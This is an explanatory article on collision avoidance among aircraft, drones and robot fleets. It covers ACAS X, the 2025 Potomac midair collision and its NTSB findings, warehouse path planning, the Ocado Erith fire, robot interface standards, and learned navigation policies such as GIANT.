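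Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If the probability of a collision without an alert is 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty for not alerting is 0.5, so the system gives no alert. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty for not alerting is 10. An alert that reduces the probability to 1 in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 2 (1 for the alert and 1 for the remaining collision risk), so the system gives the alert. A worst-case filter would intervene in both situations if the other aircraft were physically able to force a collision. ACAS X avoids many such interventions, but the quality of its table depends on how accurately it models the movement of other aircraft.

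The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for smaller drones and Xr, which is still under development, for helicopters. Some versions can also recommend turns, which are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), two aircraft that meet head-on should turn in the same direction, for example both to their own right, while in an overtaking encounter they should turn in opposite directions. When paths cross, the best combination of turns is less obvious, so ACAS Xu has a second table for coordination. The leading aircraft looks up its own advisory first, then the message it should send to the other.

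If the other aircraft doesn't coordinate, the system can still choose an advisory based on its observed motion. What it can observe depends on the other aircraft's equipment, as the NTSB report shows for aircraft with TCAS II or ACAS Xa:

| Other aircraft | Protection |
|---|---|
| No transponder or position broadcast | None |
| Position broadcast but no transponder | Traffic advisory, with ACAS Xa only |
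| Transponder without altitude | Traffic advisory below 15,500 feet |
| Transponder with altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories, without coordination |
| TCAS II or ACAS Xa in full operation | Traffic advisories and coordinated resolution advisories |

An aircraft that does not coordinate may cancel the effect of another aircraft's advisory by climbing or descending in the same direction. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed an intruder that keeps a constant horizontal and vertical velocity. Those proofs do not cover an intruder whose pilot also tries to avoid the collision.

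Simulations based on recorded types of encounter suggest that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% over TCAS while giving 65% fewer alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X also makes aircraft cross each other's altitude less often and reverses its own advice less often. Airlines have not yet confirmed these simulated results in service. RTCA, which writes the technical standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, but the NTSB found in January 2026 that no operational ACAS Xa system had been deployed. European regulators recognized the standard only in March 2025, and no US rule requires airlines to replace TCAS.

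### Drones that avoid one another by sight

Small drones often lack transponders but can carry cameras. Schilling, Schiano and Floreano (2021), in *Vision-Based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments*, flew three quadcopters that ran the same flocking algorithm but exchanged no messages and had no visual markers. A neural network on each drone detected the others in the camera images, and a tracking program estimated their positions and velocities. The drones flew together safely against cluttered backgrounds and in difficult light.

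Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that let several drones coordinate without communication (*Learning Vision-Based Agile Flight via Differentiable Physics*). With this policy, a single drone also flew through a forest at up to 20 m/s, but that result does not show how fast a group can fly safely.

Drones that rely on cameras to avoid each other have a much harder task at higher speeds. Suppose two drones approach head-on at 10 m/s each, react after 0.2 seconds and brake at 5 m/s². Each travels 2 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so they must detect each other when they are at least 24 metres apart. At 20 m/s each, that distance rises to 88 metres. In an image 640 pixels wide covering a 90° view, a 30-centimetre drone is about 5 pixels wide at 24 metres, but little more than 1 pixel wide at 88 metres.

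These experiments also don't show what happens when a drone meets another with an unfamiliar policy. Zhu and colleagues' quadcopter algorithm estimates the other aircraft's policy, but they tested it only in simulation.

### Sharing routes before take-off

Delivery companies avoid much of this problem by exchanging planned routes. Each operator's software describes a flight as a series of volumes of air, each with a start and end time. Before take-off, the software compares these volumes with those other operators have reserved. If two volumes overlap in space and time, the operator that planned later changes its route or waits.

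The volumes work like the fixed territories on the nine-cell grid, but they expire. A drone that flies through a 500-metre corridor at 25 m/s occupies it for 20 seconds. With a margin of 15 seconds before and after, it reserves the corridor for 50 seconds, and then another company's drone can use it. The companies need a common data format, but they don't have to share their control software or their customers' details. A drone delayed by wind must stay within its reserved times or obtain new ones.

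In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Wing and Zipline to make deliveries in the same airspace near Dallas without observers on the ground. The companies keep their drones apart by sharing planned routes, but this doesn't alert them to a private drone or a helicopter whose pilot hasn't shared a route.

US rules for small drones normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so companies that fly farther need a waiver or another special approval. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108. Drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, but in many places they would have priority over aircraft that don't. This would give pilots a reason to broadcast, but those without a transmitter would have to avoid drones that are almost impossible to see. According to the eCFR, the general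 right-of-way rule in force on 20 July 2026 contained no exception giving drones this priority.

In the European Union, drone flights beyond the pilot's sight usually require an authorization based on a risk assessment, although operators can use a simpler declaration for some standard types of flight. Since January 2023, member states have been able to designate areas called U-space, where drone operators must get approval for each flight from a digital service that checks for conflicts with other drone flights. Where U-space lies in uncontrolled airspace, crewed aircraft must make their positions electronically visible, so the system does not rely on drones' cameras to find them.

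### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying south along a published route over the Potomac River, and the airliner had just turned towards runway 33 on a path that crossed that route.

Both crews in the DCA midair collision were in radio contact with the same controller, unlike agents that cannot exchange messages. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the chair of the NTSB, explains how little of the information the crews needed reached them.

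About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about an airliner circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Five aircraft were approaching from the south in the dark, and from the helicopter they looked like points of light. The instructor on board answered almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. The instructor had probably identified the wrong aircraft. Only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south used runway 33, so he would have expected the airliner to continue towards runway 1, on his right, but it came from his left.

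Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. During that instruction, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight.

In visual separation, one crew agrees to avoid a particular aircraft. The controller relied on the helicopter's crew to do this, but they were avoiding the wrong aircraft. The airliner's crew had no chance to notice the mistake. The controller never told them about the helicopter, and they couldn't hear its crew because helicopters and airplanes used different radio frequencies. The controller had 12 aircraft to manage and was involved in 29 transmissions in the two minutes before the collision.

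The helicopter also broke an individual constraint, because it was at 278 feet when it collided and the maximum altitude on that part of the route was 200 feet. The crew's instruments probably showed an altitude about 100 feet too low, an error that can arise even when every component is within its permitted tolerance. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route, 260 exceeded its altitude limits at some point.

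Obeying the altitude limit would not have made the route safe, because the route's design did not keep helicopters apart from airliners. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that some operators wrongly believed the published altitudes provided this separation. The causes the investigators named include the route's position close to the approach path, the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings and the heavy reliance on visual separation.

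### What better warnings could have changed

TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, 6.5 seconds more than the estimated 12.5 seconds needed to see and avoid another aircraft. But the warning did not indicate where to look, and company rules forbade the crew to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. When investigators repeated the approach in a simulator, one of two crews rated the workload intolerable after the same warning, even without that night's gusts.

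TCAS gave no resolution advisory because it suppresses such advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Engineers set this limit at a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger false alarms. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and at least 100 variations in measurement error for each version. It counted a near-collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The NTSB reports these results:

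| Equipment | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, TCAS unchanged in the airliner | More than 50% |

With its present altitude limits, ACAS Xa would have given no resolution advisory either. The simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory, usually after 5 seconds. Real crews may not respond as reliably near the ground. The simulations also cover only one encounter, so they don't show how many false alarms a lower limit would cause elsewhere. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine whether lower limits are safe before requiring them.

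Position broadcasts could have warned both crews much earlier. With ADS-B, an aircraft transmits its satellite-derived position about once a second, and other aircraft can receive it and display its direction of travel. A suitable receiver and display would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because of a wrong transponder setting, but ground radar could have supplied it. The helicopter crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound, and pilots on that route rarely looked at the tablets because flying so low took all their attention.

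### Drones that hit aircraft and drones that hit cranes

Drones have also caused joint failures. In September 2017, a small private drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely. The drone's pilot had deliberately flown it beyond his sight. The right-of-way rule clearly required him to yield, but he could not see either aircraft. The NTSB named his resulting failure to see and avoid the helicopter as the probable cause.

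A drone that hits a fixed object has failed an individual constraint rather than a joint one. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. As with the two Waymo cars that hit one pickup truck, the second crash did not result from a conflict between the two vehicles. Exchanging route plans would have kept the drones apart, but avoiding the crane required having it on the map or detecting it in flight.

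## Collisions in robot teams

In a typical warehouse, one company owns every robot and controls the map and the radio network, so a central planner can choose all the paths and the robots don't have to predict one another. No single computer can steer all cars or aircraft this way, because they have many owners.

### One planner for the whole warehouse

Computer scientists call the planner's task multi-agent pathfinding. The planner represents the floor as a network of locations joined by links. Each robot has a start and a target, and at every time step it either waits or moves to a neighbouring location. A solution gives each robot a plan so that no two robots collide. Normally, two robots may not be in the same location at the same step, or swap places along one link. A stricter version also forbids a robot from entering a location just as another leaves it, which provides some margin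 if a robot starts late.

Finding the plans with the shortest total travel time is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Planners for large fleets therefore often use good plans that may not have the shortest total time.

One fast method, prioritized planning, ranks the robots and plans their paths in that order. Each robot gets the shortest path that avoids the paths already planned. This can fail even when a solution exists. Suppose robots A and B have to swap places from opposite ends of a three-cell corridor, and the middle cell has a bay at the side. If the planner starts with A, it sends A straight through the middle cell to B's end. A's first move keeps B out of the middle cell, and its second takes it into B's cell, which B can't leave without hitting A. Starting with B fails in the same way, although the robots could easily swap if one pulled into the bay.

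Conflict-based search would find that solution. It first plans each robot's shortest path as if the robot were alone, then looks for collisions and finds one in the middle cell at step 1. It considers two alternatives, one that bars A from that cell at that step and one that bars B. In each, it replans the barred robot's path and looks for the next collision. The number of alternatives can double with every collision, so the search may take a very long time in crowded areas.

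Both methods guarantee only that the robots won't collide if they follow their plans. The basic version of the problem assumes that every robot moves at constant speed and fits inside one cell. A robot that stalls or slips may not be where the plan puts it.

### The fire at Erith

In the warehouses of Ocado, a British online supermarket, centrally controlled robots drive on a grid above stacks of crates. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Fifteen fire engines and 100 firefighters attended, and about 800 staff left the building, according to The Grocer.

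Ocado first said that the fire at its Erith warehouse "appears to have been caused by" a collision of three robots, according to Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), dated 26 July, said outright that the collision caused the fire. A day later, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado Erith CFC* (2021) mentioned reports of two robots, not three, and said the London Fire Brigade considered the cause still unclear.

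In its statement of 26 July, Ocado did not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The planner may have assigned conflicting paths, or a robot may have failed to follow a safe one. Either way, if Ocado's account is right, central control did not prevent the collision.

The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the warehouse was working again two days later. Ocado credits its fire precautions, which could not prevent a collision but limited the damage from one. It introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019. That year, the company lost its entire Andover warehouse after an electrical fault, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*.

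### Robots from several makers

Suppose two makers each supply 20 robots to one factory, and each has thoroughly tested its own fleet. The 40 robots form 780 pairs, of which 400 contain one robot from each maker. The makers' tests would therefore cover fewer than half of the pairs that can collide.

The usual remedy is to put all the robots back under one planner. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, defines the messages for this. The German car industry association VDA developed this voluntary specification with the engineering association VDMA.

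The planner, called fleet control, sends each robot a route but releases only the first part for driving. If the robot loses its connection, it continues to the last released point, so fleet control can keep that stretch clear even when it can't reach the robot. This reserved stretch moves with the robot.

A robot may also need permission to leave its planned line, for example to drive around an obstacle. If it gets no answer in time, it must behave as if fleet control had not granted permission, so a lost message can delay it.

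Version 3.0 of VDA 5050, released in spring 2026, is the first to account for key characteristics of freely navigating robots, according to VDA (2026). These robots plan their own trajectories and must report them to fleet control, including their estimated arrival times at nearby points. Fleet control must detect and resolve deadlocks, but VDA 5050 doesn't specify how. It also contains no safety requirements and doesn't allocate responsibility for safety among the robots' makers, the companies that install them and the operators.

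Makers may instead keep separate fleet managers, which then have to coordinate. ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 21423), published in October 2026, specifies communication between industrial robots, their fleet managers and other equipment such as lifts. Its draft excluded safety-related requirements for the robot systems.

### What the safety standards cover

ISO 3691-4 is the main international safety standard for driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has a clause on detecting people in a vehicle's path and another on testing that detection. None of its clause headings mentions collisions between vehicles, although it lists traffic control as a possible part of a driverless truck system. The standard does not apply to vehicles guided solely by rails or to those intended for public areas.

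A sensor that stops a vehicle for a person may also stop it for another vehicle, but a range that is long enough for a person can be too short for an oncoming vehicle. Like the two cars in the narrow lane, vehicles that meet head-on both need room to brake. A vehicle that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop for a person standing still, but two such vehicles heading towards each other need 4 metres between them.

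The United States has its own standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), its parts cover the design, integration and operation of robots, and the third part, from 2026, describes the user's responsibilities. According to the trade website MFG Robots, the first part does not cover collaboration between robots from different makers because that counts as interoperability, not safety.

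These standards can leave a gap for mixed fleets. VDA 5050 leaves safety to other standards, and the first part of R15.08, on this reading, leaves cooperation between makers to interface specifications. The companies that install and operate a mixed fleet then have to make sure its robots don't hit one another.

### People and opponents

Even a perfect fleet planner cannot assign paths to people. A factory can fence off the robots' area, but a hospital or a shop cannot, so robots there have to predict how people will move and react.

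Opposing robot football teams also lack a common planner, although each can plan centrally for its own players. The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues tested on simulated Mars rovers would suit them poorly, because it assumes that all agents have the same reward, while the two teams want to move the ball in opposite directions. A robot that follows worst-case caution always gives way, so an opponent can take the ball from it by driving at it. A workable rule would have to limit what both teams may do, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does for cars.

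### Policies learned without communication

Robots without a central planner can also learn to avoid one another. In 2017, Chen, Liu, Everett and How applied deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to robots that don't communicate. Researchers now often compare new methods with two later policies. DRL-Nav, published by Long and colleagues in 2018, turns raw laser measurements directly into steering commands. GA3C-CADRL, by Everett, Chen and How, instead uses processed information about the other agents.

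*GIANT* (le Fevre Sejersen, Suzumura and Kayacan, 2026) includes both in a comparison, along with NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for wheeled robots that can't move sideways. In the paper's own method, also called GIANT, each robot first plans a path around the fixed obstacles on its map, ignoring the other robots. A learned policy then steers it along this path. The policy uses laser measurements with a range of 3.5 metres and estimates the position and velocity of anything moving nearby. A graph neural network within the policy processes these estimates.

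All robots train with the same policy in six simulated environments. A robot receives 15 points for reaching its goal and loses 25 for colliding. It also gains points for progress along its path and loses a few for coming within 0.3 metres of another robot.

These rewards discourage collisions but don't forbid them. Suppose a robot can either stand still indefinitely or make one attempt to reach its goal, with a probability p of colliding. Ignoring the smaller rewards and discounting, the attempt earns 15(1 − p) − 25p = 15 − 40p points on average, which is positive whenever p is below 37.5%.

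The tests covered four kinds of environment with different numbers of robots, and included errors in all measurements. A robot succeeded if it reached its goal within two minutes without a collision. The table shows the proportion of robots that succeeded, then the proportion that collided, for the largest team in each environment.

| Method | Circle, 40 robots | Doorway, 15 robots | Corridor, 16 robots | Random obstacles, 40 robots |
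|---|---|---|---|---|
| NH-ORCA | 72.5% / 17.5% | 32.7% / 45.3% | 80.0% / 19.4% | 97.3% / 2.8% |
| DRL-Nav | 5.0% / 80.0% | 91.3% / 2.7% | 82.5% / 0% | 95.3% / 0.5% |
| GA3C-CADRL | 52.5% / 47.5% | 14.7% / 84.6% | 20.0% / 80.0% | 83.8% / 15.7% |
| GIANT | 95.0% / 5.0% | 96.7% / 0% | 97.5% / 0% | 99.3% / 0% |

GIANT had or shared the highest success rate in every test, and its lead was largest in crowds. With ten robots in the circle, all four methods succeeded every time. At the doorway, DRL-Nav got every robot through in both the five-robot and ten-robot tests, with less delay than GIANT. Even with only five robots at the doorway, NH-ORCA had a success rate of 32% and a collision rate of 64%.

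The comparison also favours GIANT in some respects. GIANT's developers ran the comparison, retrained DRL-Nav themselves, and used enlarged versions of GIANT's training environments for the tests. GA3C-CADRL had no training in narrow spaces. Every percentage for the circle with 40 robots corresponds to a whole number of robots out of 40, so these results may come from a single run. In the corridor, the rates for NH-ORCA and for DRL-Nav each add up to more than 100% when stuck robots are included, so some of them must be wrong.

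Stronger evidence comes from 250 further trials with 15 robots at the doorway, which tested GIANT with and without its graph neural network. Removing the network raised the robots' average speed from 0.42 to 0.57 m/s, but also raised the share that collided from zero to 4.6%. Information about how neighbours move therefore seems important for the policy's safety, so it matters whether those neighbours behave as they did in training.

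### Neighbours with a different policy

In GIANT's tests, all robots share one policy. A robot trained this way may learn, for example, that the others slow down at a doorway when it doesn't. If it meets a robot from another maker that has learned the same thing, both may keep going and collide.

Le Fevre Sejersen and colleagues leave non-cooperative neighbours and teams with different types of robot to future work. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) also assumes that all agents have the same dynamics, type of observations, policy architecture and communication protocol, and differ only in size, current state and goal. Its robots exchange learned messages, and it reports near-expert performance even when some messages are lost.

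GIANT's results therefore don't show how far success would fall among unfamiliar robots, or whether a safety filter would restore it. Tests of conventional planners by Gao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. ORCA often failed in dense crowds that ignored the robot, and SICNav collided when its neighbours did not behave as it predicted.

The GIANT comparison also shows that a learned policy can do badly in unfamiliar surroundings. GA3C-CADRL succeeded in every trial with ten robots among random obstacles, but in only 28% of trials with five robots at a doorway. The neighbours still ran the same policy, so the comparison did not test whether neighbours with a different policy would have a larger or smaller effect.

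A safety filter for unfamiliar neighbours could aim for passive safety, which means the robot stops before a neighbour reaches it. At GIANT's maximum speed of 1 m/s, a robot that reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.7 metres to stop before a neighbour approaching at the same speed reaches it. This is well within the laser's 3.5-metre range.

At a crowded doorway, however, a robot almost always has a neighbour within 1.7 metres that could turn towards it, so the filter would keep most robots still.
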